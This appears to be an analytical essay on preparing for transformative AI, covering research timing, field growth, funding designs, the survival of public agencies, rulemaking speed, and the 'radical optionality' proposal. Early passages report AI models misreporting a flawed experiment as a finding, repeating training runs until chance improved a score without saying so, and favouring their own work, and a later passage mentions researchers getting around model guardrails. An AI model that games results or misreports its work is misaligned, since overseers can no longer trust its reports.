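Hobbhahn hoped that the first AI able to do safety research would compress a century of human work into less than a year. If it did, there would be little point in paying people to spend twelve years on a programme that it could finish in weeks.

The research group Epoch AI has tested how close AI is to doing the group's own work. In an October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye graded the work as they would an employee's (2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements. Every piece of work would still have needed revision.

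Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the November results were better, but that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings.

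The errors can be hard to spot. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment in which it gave other models too little room to answer. As a result, 22% of the runs returned nothing, and Astra reported this as an important finding about the models' abilities. A funder can't easily solve this by having AI review the work, because in November the models preferred their own output to better human work.

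A test of original research gave a similar result (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and asked each to invent a better way to train AI models. Epoch compared their results with a method that human researchers had published and the models had never seen. After an adjustment for speed, Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, apparently by copying older ideas. Fable 5 achieved none. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Sol's report didn't mention the repeats.

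These are good reasons not to hand safety research over to AI in 2026, but the argument for waiting is about later systems. Epoch has already dropped one task, basic chart-making, from its tests because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time. Owen and Bye describe progress as exceptionally fast. A funder shouldn't plan on AI still making the same mistakes in 2031.

How much people gain by starting early depends on how fast AI eventually becomes. Take a programme that would need ten years of human work, and suppose that trustworthy AI researchers become available in January 2029. A team could start in January 2027 or wait for the AI:

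| Speed-up from 2029 | Finish if people start in 2027 | Finish if they wait | Time saved by starting early |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | January 2037 | January 2039 | 2 years |
| 2 times | January 2033 | January 2034 | 1 year |
| 10 times | October 2029 | January 2030 | About 10 weeks |
| 100 times | End of January 2029 | Early February 2029 | About a week |

A two-year head start saves two years divided by the speed-up from AI, or about ten weeks if AI works at ten times human speed. If Hobbhahn's hope comes true, starting early saves almost nothing. But ten weeks could be important if a company will only wait three months. In three months, AI working at ten times human speed could do two and a half years' worth of a ten-year programme, so people would have to finish the other seven and a half years' worth beforehand. AI would have to work 40 times as fast as people to do the whole programme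 in that time.

The table is also based on the assumption that people can trust the results. A computer can check a formal proof, so some mathematical work is safer to leave to AI than experiments, where a design flaw can produce a result that looks like a discovery. The most useful work to do in advance is probably work that makes AI's research easier to check, such as stating the open problems precisely and building tests that expose false results. It also takes years to train people who can tell when an impressive answer is wrong.

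### What field growth buys

A research field that grows by 15% a year doubles in about five years (1.15⁵ ≈ 2.01). If it kept growing at that rate for thirty years, it would be about 66 times its original size (1.15³⁰ ≈ 66). This rate is within the 10–25% range that MacAskill and Taylor estimated for the effective altruism community's past growth.

The 66 shows what compounding would do if nothing changed. It isn't a forecast, because small differences in the rate have an enormous effect over thirty years:

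| Yearly growth | Size after 5 years | Size after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times | 17 times |
| 15% | 2 times | 66 times |
| 20% | 2.5 times | 237 times |

Growth also slows as a field runs short of jobs, supervisors or money. Suppose AI safety can never exceed 20 times its present size, and its growth slows smoothly from 15% a year as it approaches that limit. It would still almost double in five years, but after thirty it would be only about 16 times its present size. If growth stayed at 15%, it would be about 66 times its present size by then, but five years of data would hardly distinguish the two cases.

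Research output also grows more slowly than the number of researchers. If people increasingly duplicated one another's work, so that output grew with the square root of their number, a field 66 times larger would produce about eight times as much.

Growth slows research at first, because experienced researchers have to spend time teaching. Suppose one field spends a fifth of its time on training in order to grow by 15% a year, while another that starts at the same size trains nobody and doesn't grow. The growing field takes four years to catch up in total research done. After five years it has done 8% more, and after thirty almost 12 times as much. If new researchers take a year or two to become useful, it might still be behind after five years.

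Founding a large doctoral programme is a poor way to prepare for AI in 2031 but an excellent one for 2056. Short retraining courses for experienced engineers could help sooner, since they take less time to teach and graduates can start work within months.

### How to pay for it

Funders can choose how quickly their money reaches researchers and how easily they can move it later. The times below are rough guides:

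| Design | Time until research starts | When the funder can change direction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short grants | Months | At each renewal, often yearly | They discourage long sequences of work |
| Fellowships | Months | With each new intake | People may leave just as they become skilled |
| Staged awards | Months, with a pause at each review | At each review | Reviews take time and favour visible progress |
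| Endowments | A year or more | Whenever the trustees choose, within the founding terms | They spend little in the early years |

Short grants suit work that people could use by 2031. In July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, which offered researchers between £50,000 and £1 million each. A funder can shift such money to new problems as soon as the existing grants end, but that flexibility makes short grants a weak basis for a ten-year sequence of research. With one-year grants, a ten-year project needs nine renewals. If each renewal has an 85% chance of being approved, the project has about a 23% chance of getting all nine. With three-year awards it would need only three renewals, and its chance would be about 61%.

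Fellowships are almost as easy to redirect, and they also add people to the field. Recent projects in Anthropic's programme range from interpreting single neurons to auditing long conversations. To make long conversations easier to audit, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, averaged a model's internal activity over each whole turn, which gives an auditor far fewer features to read. An AI judge preferred the resulting descriptions 77% of the time, but they were worse for identifying a particular turn (74%, compared with 95% for the older method). A company can learn this much from a fellowship without committing a permanent team, but the fellows need somewhere to go next for the work to continue.

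A funder can stage its awards, giving each project a small sum first and then more to those that do well. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency planned part of its Safeguarded AI programme this way in 2025, with small awards for developing proposals and then £18 million for one organisation. Staging lets the funder stop before it spends most of the money. But the reviews can take up too much time on short timelines. If each of three reviews holds up the work for four months, the project loses a year, which is a fifth of the time available if AI arrives in five years. The funder can avoid most of this delay by letting the team keep working during the reviews.

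An endowment is the most natural way to pay for work with decades of sequential steps, because researchers don't have to persuade a new funder every few years. But an endowment that can spend only its investment returns is badly suited to AI arriving early. A $100 million endowment that pays out 4% a year will have spent about $20 million after five years, enough to employ 20 researchers at $200,000 a year each. If AI arrived then, the original $100 million would still be unspent. The founders could reduce this risk by letting the trustees spend the capital too.

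The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, resembles a very large endowment. After the company's restructuring in October 2025, the foundation held a stake worth about $130 billion and pledged $25 billion to health and to making society more resilient to AI. Its wealth would probably grow fastest if AI advanced quickly, which is when safety researchers would need money most urgently. But the research it funded might give OpenAI reasons to slow down, which could reduce the value of the foundation's shares.

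## How long public bodies last and how fast they change

Money for decades of research is useful only if the organisations that spend it still exist. Regulators and testing bodies can fail by closing before anyone needs them, or by surviving without keeping up with their subject. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) gives American examples of both. In 1995 a new majority in Congress dismantled the Bureau of Mines, which dated from the early twentieth century, within three months, and more than 1,200 people lost their jobs. A helium reserve that the government set up in the 1920s to supply a fleet of airships still existed when that Congress took office.

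### How many bodies close

US federal agencies close more often than Herbert Kaufman's 1976 study suggested, according to *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002). Kaufman found that only 15% of the agencies that existed in 1923 had disappeared by 1973, which seemed to confirm political scientists' long-held belief that government agencies almost never close. But his method missed the many agencies that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973. He also counted only agencies inside executive departments, which may last longer than independent ones.

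Lewis instead followed 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997, and 251 of them had closed by the end of that period. His article gives this as 62%, but 251 of 426 is 59%, the figure in his later work.

These numbers depend on what counts as closing. Lewis started from the government's list of terminated agencies and removed those that had only changed their name or moved whole into a larger agency. An agency counted as closed if it lost all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. Its work usually continued elsewhere. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it created a new transport board to do the commission's remaining work. The government was stepping up its fight against drugs when it replaced four narcotics agencies with the Drug Enforcement Administration, but those four still counted as closed. By contrast, the US and UK AI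 safety institutes, which their governments renamed in 2025, would probably count as surviving.

When an agency closes, it is therefore often being reorganised. A reorganisation may do little harm over thirty years, but it could be disastrous in the year that transformative AI arrives, if the people who test AI models are moving offices and waiting for new legal powers.

Dividing the number of closures by the total number of years that the agencies were open gives an average yearly risk. Two more studies allow a comparison. Boin, Kofman and colleagues (2016), in *Does organizational adaptation really matter?*, followed 142 independent US agencies from 1933 to 2011. Greasley and Hanretty (2014), in *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism*, studied 723 British arm's-length bodies, which do public work without direct orders from ministers. If the yearly risk, h, stays the same,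 the chance that a body survives t years is (1 − h)ᵗ:

| Bodies | Average yearly risk | Open after 5 years | Open after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman's US agencies of 1923 | 0.3% | 98% | 91% |
| Independent US agencies, 1933–2011 | 1.5% | 93% | 64% |
| US bodies founded in the New Deal, 1933–1936 | 2.5% | 88% | 47% |
| US agencies created in 1946–1997 | 4% | 82% | 29% |
| British arm's-length bodies, 1985–2008 | 7.4% | 68% | 10% |

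A planner who relied on Kaufman would expect nine in ten of today's AI bodies to last until 2056, while one who relied on Lewis would expect three in ten. The British risk of closure is high partly because nearly half of the data comes from advisory committees, which have few staff and are easy to close. Executive bodies, which do work of their own, had about half the committees' risk.

### The dangerous early years

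The table assumes a constant risk, but real bodies are most at risk when they are young. In *Political Learning from Rare Events*, Carpenter and Lewis (2004) used Lewis's data and found that an agency's risk rises at first, peaks at about five years and then falls. This contradicts the old idea that an agency is most vulnerable just after it opens and grows safer every year.

Their explanation is that politicians need time to find out whether a new agency is competent and does what they wanted. They learn this mainly from scandals and failures, which are rare. Closing an agency is also expensive and hard to reverse, so politicians don't close one at the first sign of trouble. Agencies that survive this period have presumably given politicians less reason to close them.

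The New Deal bodies, which President Franklin Roosevelt's government created during the Depression, fit the idea that public bodies are most likely to close when they are young. Of these bodies, 30% closed within five years, and only slightly more than half survived for ten. A constant risk of 2.5% a year would have closed 12% within five years and left 78% open after ten. Yet almost a third lasted at least fifty years, a little more than the constant risk predicts, because few closed between those ages.

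This pattern is a problem for anyone preparing for AI to arrive early. A body founded in 2026 would reach the age at which closure is most likely in 2031. If it survived at the same rate as the New Deal bodies, its chance of still being open then would be about 70%, well below the 82% or 88% estimated from the averages.

Lewis found that a public body's risk of closure was more than twice as high in wartime, when presidents reorganise the government to fight. An AI emergency might similarly lead a government to break up its testing body just when it needed the test results.

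### Who closes them, and why

In the United States, much of an agency's risk of being terminated comes from elections. Lewis found that the yearly risk was about 67% higher when the president was from a different party than the president in office when the agency was created. The risk more than tripled when one party had controlled both the White House and Congress at the agency's creation and the other party later controlled both.

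An institution's founders might hope that their allies stay in power for five years, but over thirty years they should expect opponents to govern about half the time. In Lewis's data, the president came from the other party in 46% of the years. If a body had a yearly risk of termination of 3% under friendly presidents and 5% under hostile ones, it would have a 29% chance of surviving fifteen years of each, compared with 40% for thirty years under friendly presidents.

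The party that founds a public body can also be the one that closes it. Democrats founded the New Deal bodies, and 83% of those that had closed by 2007 did so under a Democratic president and a Democratic Congress. The bodies that provided emergency relief lasted eight years on average. Ministers could likewise close an AI emergency team if its first few years pass quietly and they conclude that the emergency is over.

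In *The Politics of Agency Death*, James, Petrovsky and colleagues studied Britain's executive agencies, which deliver services for ministries, from 1989 to 2012. Ministers tended to close agencies that previous ministers had created, especially those that attracted a lot of media attention. Agencies that missed their performance targets were no more likely to close than those that met them, and replacements performed no better than the agencies they replaced.

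Greasley and Hanretty, however, found that arm's-length bodies were at no greater risk when the government's politics had moved away from those of their founding government. The two results are compatible, because Greasley and Hanretty left out executive agencies, and a new minister from the same party may want to make a mark even when the government's politics haven't changed. Arm's-length bodies may also survive because they adjust to each new government, or because parties spare each other's creations to avoid retaliation.

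Regulators survived particularly well in Greasley and Hanretty's data, with about half the closure risk of bodies set up to represent interest groups. Closing a regulator can alarm investors, who want stable rules. This should help an AI regulator survive, provided companies prefer predictable rules to none.

However, an agency that loses some of its powers still counts as surviving in the survival data. Britain's Food Standards Agency opened in 2000, after a decade of food scares had destroyed public trust in the ministry that both promoted farming and policed food safety. The government elected in 2010 considered abolishing the agency, but instead took away its responsibility for food labelling and for checking that food matched its description. Horse meat later turned up in ready meals sold as beef, and the national auditors linked the scandal to the changes.

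The finding about performance should worry an AI testing body most, because it suggests that a minister who wants a new institution may close the body even if it is good at spotting dangerous models. But performance targets are a crude measure, and ministers might hesitate to close a body that had just prevented a disaster, although they usually wouldn't know that it had.

### Protection from political control

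A legislature can insulate an agency, which means giving it legal protection from the politicians who might want to control it. Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, tested whether insulation from the president makes American agencies last longer. With other features held equal, his estimates imply the following effects:

| Feature | Expected lifetime multiplied by |
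|---|---|
| Congress created the agency by law | 1.6 |
| Its leaders serve fixed terms | 1.5 |
| No party may hold more than a set number of seats | 3.2 |
| Its budget requests bypass the White House's normal review | 4.1 |
| A commission runs it, instead of one head | 0.5 |

The estimate for fixed terms is the least certain. Being run by a commission appears, on its own, to shorten an agency's life, perhaps because critics see commissions as slow and inefficient. But an agency run by a commission with both fixed terms and party limits would last about 2.5 times as long as an agency run by one head with neither.

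Lewis offers two explanations. The first is that some of these features make an agency legally harder to close. The second is that they keep its policies closer to what Congress wants. Because the views of Congress change more slowly than those of successive presidents, Congress then has less reason to turn against the agency. Lewis could not measure the agencies' policies, so the second explanation remains an assumption.

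Insulation can also be weaker in practice than in law. Lewis cites research showing that presidents gained control of the National Labor Relations Board, whose members serve fixed terms, in about two years on average, just by filling vacancies. Lewis's data end in 1997. Fixed terms also protect officials only as long as the courts stop presidents from dismissing them.

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise legislators on the scientific and technical effects of government decisions. Because the office belonged to Congress, the president had little control over it and its budget didn't go through the White House's normal review. This didn't protect it from Congress itself, and Republicans closed it in 1995 after winning control there. Carpenter and Lewis report that the party's leaders presented the closure as a way to cut Congress's own spending, but that many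 Republicans also resented the office's move into subjects outside its original remit, such as health care. Democrats had overlooked this expansion while they were in charge.

An AI advisory body that answers only to a legislature would be vulnerable in the same way. Its founders need to ask who could close it, because that may not be the person they distrust most.

In the New Deal study, the effect of a protection depended on the body's age. Bodies run by a board or commission were at higher risk until they were about six and a half years old, and at lower risk afterwards. For bodies outside existing departments, the same change came at about five and a half years. A new independent body may have no powerful department to defend it, while an old one has had time to find allies.

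The exact ages are not very reliable, because the study covered only 63 bodies and one of its measures gave the opposite pattern. By that measure, distance from the president protected bodies at first and endangered them after about 14 years. Still, the study supports an option that Lewis's averages would not reveal. A government could start an AI testing body inside a strong ministry and make it independent after five or six years. The plan's weakness is that a later government would have to give up control of the body.

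### Decisions that outlast the founders

Founding choices can also shape what a body does. Boin and his co-authors quote Harold Seidman, a scholar of public administration, who thought that the initial choice of agency and the design of its programme could irrevocably set its later course.

A public body can follow its founding rules and soon produce a result its founder dislikes, as Britain's Independent Television Commission did in its first year. A 1990 law, passed under Margaret Thatcher, required the commission to sell licences to private broadcasters. It refused one to an existing broadcaster whom Thatcher admired, and she wrote to the company's chairman that she was "heartbroken" and painfully aware that the law was her own. In 2003 a new law merged the commission and four other regulators into a single body, Ofcom, which had to be built from organisations with different traditions.

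Most of the statistical evidence for founding effects is about survival rather than behaviour. Greasley and Hanretty, for instance, found that regulators last longer, but they relied on the purpose for which governments set them up. Their finding doesn't show that those regulators still pursued that purpose twenty years later, or pursued it well.

Even so, founders of AI institutions have good reason to be careful about what they make permanent. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic did not exist in 1996, so a law written that year to supervise the leading computer companies could not have named them, and a regulator set up under it would have hired experts on quite different technology. Over thirty years, a regulator has to cope with turnover among the companies it supervises as well as among the politicians who supervise it.

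### Can regulators still write rules quickly?

A regulator that survives must also be able to change its rules. In the United States, an agency normally publishes a proposed rule, invites public comment and then issues a final version, which people can challenge in court. Since the early 1990s, many legal scholars have argued that this process has "ossified". They say the courts, the White House and Congress have added so many checks that agencies take far too long to issue rules, or avoid issuing them at all.

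Yackee and Yackee, in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, checked this against 2,718 rules that the Department of the Interior issued between 1950 and 1990. Scholars had generally dated the start of ossification to the mid-1970s, so they compared the years before and after. They found only a small difference in speed. The department finished most rules within a year of proposing them, and the vast majority within two. Their earlier study of rules from across the federal government, covering 1983 to 2006, and Stuart Shapiro's 2002 comparison of American states had also found no strong evidence of ossification.

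Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied that they had tested the wrong claim. Pierce, a law professor who had long argued that rulemaking was too slow, accepts that agencies can issue routine rules quickly. He thinks the problem is with the roughly 100 rules a year that are controversial and have large economic effects. An average over thousands of minor rules gives almost no information about them.

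Pierce also objects that Yackee and Yackee began measuring too late in the process. Courts reject final rules that differ too much from the proposal, so agencies do most of the work before they publish anything. He cites a study of 90 rulemakings at the Environmental Protection Agency, which spent an average of four years on a rule before proposing it and another year and a half before making it final. And he argues that the courts had slowed agencies well before 1975, in which case comparing the periods before and after that year would miss much of the effect.

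Pierce is probably right about the kind of rule that matters most for AI. A rule that could stop a company from releasing its best model would affect billions of dollars, and the company could afford to fight it in court. But his evidence is also limited. He concedes that nobody had systematically measured how long high-stakes rules take across a large sample, and most of the studies he relies on cover only one or a few rules.

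The difference between the two accounts is large enough to determine whether a regulator is ready for early arrival. At the Environmental Protection Agency's average pace, a rule that officials began drafting in January 2027 would become final in mid-2032. The hypothetical regulator with a four-year lead time needed only one year for its first binding rules. If those rules took five and a half years, its lead time would be eight and a half years.

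Regulation would still take time without court review. Pierce's example of an efficient regulator is a board that Congress set up in 1852 to stop steamboats from exploding. No court could review its decisions, and he praises it for doing what was necessary within five years. A similar board for AI that started in 2026 would be just in time for transformative AI in 2031, if AI models were no harder to understand than boilers.

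Yackee and Yackee found that the Interior Department usually finished routine work within a year. Once the main rules are in force, updating a list of approved tests is closer to that kind of work. A regulator could therefore change fairly quickly if its founding law settled the big questions, such as who must submit to testing, and left the details of the tests to minor rules. But a year is still a long time if AI companies release new models every few months.

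### Does adapting help a body survive?

Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen concluded from their study of New Deal bodies that no combination of design features guarantees survival, and that founders should design for adaptation instead. They didn't measure adaptation, but inferred its importance because some well-protected bodies ended early while some poorly protected ones lasted.

A 2016 study by Boin and colleagues tracked every change in how 142 agencies described their missions in the government's official manual. Of these agencies, 42 never changed their mission, while 13 changed it at least 20 times. The study found that changing mission made no clear difference to whether an agency survived.

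But timing seemed to matter a great deal. An agency that changed its mission the year before Congress passed a law affecting it was about seven times as likely to close. One that changed its mission two years after such a law had about an eighth of the usual risk of closing. The researchers concluded that agencies do best when they wait for clear instructions and then follow them.

This may exaggerate the danger of acting first. Only about 50 of the 4,885 agency-years in the data involve a change in the year before a law. An agency in trouble might also rewrite its mission to save itself while Congress is preparing to reorganise it, in which case the trouble would explain both the early change and the closure. Finally, an agency can transform its methods without changing its mission statement, so mission statements are an imperfect measure of change.

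An AI body could do worse by waiting for instructions than by risking closure. Suppose its staff realise in 2028 that the greatest danger comes from models that companies use internally, while the law mentions only models on sale. If they wait for a new law that passes in 2031, the body may survive but be useless. If they start inspecting internal models without one, they give hostile politicians the same complaint that Republicans had about the Office of Technology Assessment.

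The founding law can reduce this conflict by requiring the body to change. It could require staff to review their methods every year and extend testing to any new use of AI that meets a stated level of danger. New work would then fall within the body's mandate and be harder to attack as overreach, though this wouldn't protect the body from a majority that disliked the mandate itself.

### What insulation costs

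Protection from politicians helps a public body last, but it also makes a bad one harder to correct. Lewis's main worry in his 2004 article was that insulated agencies would accumulate while others died, leaving presidents with a bureaucracy they couldn't direct. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen add that an agency with no fear of closure may have less reason to adapt. An insulated AI regulator that misjudged the technology could keep approving dangerous models, or blocking useful safety tools, for years after others had noticed the mistake.

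The survival figures give a rough idea of how much rigidity is worth accepting. Suppose insulation cuts a body's yearly risk from 4% to 2.5%. Its chance of being open rises from 82% to 88% after five years, and from 29% to 47% after thirty. Multiplying that chance by the body's readiness if it is still open shows what insulation has to achieve:

| Date of arrival | Readiness of an exposed body, if open | Readiness an insulated body needs to match it |
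|---|---|---|
| After 5 years | 80% | 74% |
| After 30 years | 80% | 50% |

Insulation does little for a body that has to be ready in five years, and even a small loss of readiness would cancel the benefit. If the New Deal pattern holds, independence could even shorten the body's life in that period. Over thirty years, insulation is worth having even if it makes the body considerably less able to change. But a rigid body could also fall much further behind in that time, and 50% readiness would be optimistic for one still using tests from 2026.

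Founders could protect the director's term and the budget, which a hostile minister would attack, while leaving the tests and technical rules easy to revise. There is some evidence for protecting the budget first. James and colleagues found that British agencies were somewhat more likely to survive if they depended less on government funding. An AI regulator could get that independence by charging the companies it inspects, but it would then have a financial reason to keep those companies happy.

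## Building government capacity before writing strict rules

A regulator whose technical rules are easy to revise still needs people who can tell when to revise them. Regulatory capacity is the staff, information, tools and legal powers that a government needs to regulate well. Some policy researchers think governments should build this capacity as fast as they can and put off strict rules until officials know what the rules should require.

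### Why law falls behind technology

Legal scholars use the term "pacing problem" for the tendency of technology to change faster than legislatures and regulators can respond. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, expect AI to be an unusually bad case because AI companies don't always know what their own models can do, and people are slow to accept exponential growth. For over a decade, for example, the International Energy Agency repeatedly predicted that growth in solar power would level off or fall, while the industry grew by about 25% a year, doubling in size roughly every three years.

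Legislators can also act too early. In 1992 the US Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act to deal with people taping music at home, and the personal computer made most of it obsolete almost at once. Such laws are hard to change, because passing a new one can be as difficult as passing the first.

Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, propose an approach they call radical optionality. They argue that governments should avoid overregulating AI for now, while they gather information, hire experts and obtain flexible legal powers. The approach is radical because they think governments should be willing to commit almost unlimited money, effort and political capital to being able to choose well later.

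### Four premises and a missing one

Their argument requires only that transformative AI be a real possibility within ten years. Ord's numbers imply a chance of between 20% and 50% that it arrives by 2036. Even Erdil, whose median estimate for full automation is 2040, could accept the premise.

They also assume that nobody knows what transformative AI will be able to do, how dangerous it will be or how society should respond. People who are sure that AI will remain an ordinary tool would disagree, and they have little use for emergency options. People who are sure that superintelligence would be fatal would also disagree, and they already know which option to take.

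The third premise is that some government oversight is inevitable, because transformative AI would have military as well as civilian uses. Winter and Bullock point out that even firm believers in free markets don't want private citizens to buy nuclear weapons. Later events support their view. Mills (2026) reports in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* that in June the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found ways around the models' safety guardrails. This was the first time the United States had applied export controls directly to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

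Finally, they assume that capacity takes years to build, so a government that waits until transformative AI exists will be too late. The Environmental Protection Agency's slow pace in issuing major rules supports this. But testing can start sooner than rulemaking. The UK founded its testing body in 2023 and was examining unreleased models the following year.

The conclusion also depends on officials being able to see that AI has become dangerous while they still have time to act, a condition that isn't on their list. They might have little or no time if a company's models improve sharply within a few months and the company uses them only internally.

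### What each measure would deliver

Suppose a government passes the necessary laws and finds the money in January 2027. These are rough guesses at what it would have after two years and after fifteen:

| Measure | End of 2028 | End of 2041 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Test results and security details from a handful of companies | A long record to compare new models with, if officials keep updating the questions |
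| Whistleblower protection | A legal channel and perhaps a few disclosures | Court rulings that show staff how far the protection goes |
| Evaluations | Tests of current models, many of them already too easy | Teams that have replaced their tests many times |
| Security | Written standards, and better defences at companies that want government contracts | Data centres that can resist foreign intelligence services |
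| Hiring | A few dozen specialists and a list of outside experts to call | Senior officials who have spent their careers on AI |

Reporting means companies send information to an agency in confidence, whereas transparency laws make them publish it. The Biden administration proposed a reporting rule under which, Winter and Bullock estimate, about five companies would each have sent one email every few months. The companies didn't object to the basic idea, but the rule relied on the Defense Production Act, a law meant for national emergencies, and officials dropped it after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. A reporting system that depends on one president's order may not last even two years. Congress has considered narrower replacements. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes an October bill that would have the defence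 secretary set reporting requirements for large AI contractors.

Whistleblower protection is the quickest measure, because it works as soon as the law is in force and needs few staff. California already protects employees who report crimes and other violations, but AI can be dangerous without anyone breaking the law. Winter and Bullock think Anthropic could probably have legally released, without warning, a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. California's newer AI law covers warnings about catastrophic risks, but only from employees whose job is to assess or manage them. A bipartisan federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover anyone who reports a substantial and specific danger to the public.

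For evaluations, they want Congress to give the government's testing centre a legal basis, more money and a wider remit, and to help independent testers such as METR and Apollo Research grow. Security matters to their strategy because a developer that finds its model dangerous before release can delay it, but loses that option if a foreign government has already stolen a copy. They suggest making security standards voluntary but requiring companies to meet them to win federal contracts, as the Pentagon already does for cybersecurity.

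Winter and Bullock consider hiring the most important measure, but AI companies can pay many times what a government can, and US federal hiring is slow. They propose a reserve corps of private-sector experts who would advise the government in an emergency. The corps could be ready by 2028, but most experts with current skills will be working for the companies the government needs advice about.

### The case for leaving AI alone

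The libertarian writer Adam Thierer favours "permissionless innovation", in which companies may build what they like while the government enforces existing laws and encourages voluntary standards. The history of early regulation partly supports this view. Winter and Bullock accept that excessive rules on nuclear power have probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths, because people breathed pollution from the fuels burnt instead. They also think the US government's hands-off treatment of the early internet looks better in hindsight than its law on home taping.

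A defender of this view can go further and argue that capacity is not neutral, because an agency with two hundred specialists and a large budget will look for things to regulate. Winter and Bullock call this the problem of giving the government a hammer. They reply that elected politicians should supervise the agency, and that reporting and testing give officials little power to abuse.

Dean Ball, a policy writer, and separately Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed systems in which the government licenses private regulators to oversee AI companies. Private regulators would find it easier to pay competitive salaries and change the rules quickly. But the government would still need much of the same expertise to judge whether they were any good.

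The US government is a difficult example for supporters of permissionless innovation. According to Mills, Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 made security assessments voluntary and ruled out mandatory licensing before release. Yet that same month the Commerce Department imposed export licensing on Anthropic. Officials intervened anyway once they were worried enough, and they had fewer expert advisers than they could have had.

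### The case for stopping first

Strict regulators would shift the burden of proof to companies. Under a licensing system like the one for new medicines, a company would have to show that a model was safe before releasing it, or even before building it. Ord would prefer a moratorium on superintelligence, which would go further but could still leave today's models in use.

Winter and Bullock's reasoning about options can also support the argument for stopping. As with Arrow and Fisher's wilderness, people who delay superintelligence can still build it later, but may be unable to undo it once it exists. Nobody can yet offer the proof that a licensing body would ask for. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s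 Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

Winter and Bullock answer that restrictions in democracies might not make the world safer if authoritarian states kept developing AI. They add that powerful AI could also prevent disasters, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war. Both points are weaker against an international moratorium with inspections than against a national one, but an international moratorium would be much harder to agree on.

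Winter and Bullock also argue that supporters of a moratorium should back their measures in the meantime, since a ban had no realistic chance of becoming law soon. Inspectors would certainly need trained staff and good information. But political attention is limited, and they note that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. If it passes one major AI law in the next five years, a law on reporting could take the place of a stricter one. Future of Life Institute's *How to Govern AI When You Can't Predict the Future*, a podcast interview with Bullock, discusses the related worry that the strategy is convenient for the AI industry.

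### Are the measures nearly free?

Winter and Bullock claim that the burden on companies would be negligible and that taxpayers would bear almost the whole cost. They argue that even a 5% chance of helping would justify a measure's cost a thousand times over.

A measure that costs £120 million and has a 5% chance of working breaks even if success is worth £2.4 billion, which is plausible for almost anything that makes an AI catastrophe less likely. For the expected benefit to be a thousand times the cost, success would have to be worth £2.4 trillion. That is possible if the measure prevents a disaster, but not if it only improves the government's information a little.

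The bigger problem is that nearly every measure passes this test, so it can't help a minister choose between them. The test also leaves out harm. A measure with a 5% chance of helping and a 6% chance of doing equal damage isn't worth adopting even if it's free. Winter and Bullock recognise that governments should avoid counterproductive measures, but assume their own carry little risk.

Reporting carries at least one serious risk, which is that an agency holding companies' test results and details of their security arrangements becomes a good target for spies and criminals. In November 2026 somebody attacked the computer systems of the UK's work and pensions ministry, and the government said the speed and nature of the attack suggested that AI tools had enabled it. If a government can't protect the information, collecting less of it may be safer.

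### Who decides, and who might abuse the decision

Governments are supposed to act once the need for regulation is clear, but people can disagree about when that is. Kokotajlo and Tadepalli looked at much of the same evidence and reached very different conclusions about 2027. Politicians often wait for an incident. In August 2026, after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pressed for a committee vote on the FRONTIER Act and for new language on containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Governments could instead decide in advance which events would bring a rule into force, though they would still have to agree on the events.

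Officials could also misuse their powers. Winter and Bullock left broader emergency powers off their list because a government could use them to punish opponents or entrench itself. They cite the Pentagon's contract dispute with Anthropic, in which they think officials used powers meant for foreign adversaries against an American company. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that one of the government's actions was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but in September an appeals court upheld a similar action under a different law.

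Winter and Bullock suggest that governments use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. This would help prevent abuses that officials need AI to carry out, but not those a minister could commit by signing a letter.

*Radical Optionality* (LawAI, 2026) leaves out emergency powers, which makes its strategy safer but less complete. LawAI's announcement of the essay lists legal authorities among the things governments should build. Yet most of the essay's specific measures provide information, and none would let an agency block a company's work on a model. A well-informed government that needed to stop a model's training or release would have to pass a law in a hurry or stretch the old emergency powers that worry Winter and Bullock. One remedy is to write a narrow power into law in advance, with a short time limit and quick court review.

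### If danger comes before capacity

A strict rule passed now would help if AI became dangerous before the government was ready. In an invented example, the rule prevents 30 units of harm in that case and none if the government is ready first, because it could then respond well without the rule. In both cases, the rule also causes 10 units of harm through lost benefits and mistakes by inexperienced officials. If p is the chance that danger comes first, the rule is worth having when 30p is more than 10, which means p is above one-third.

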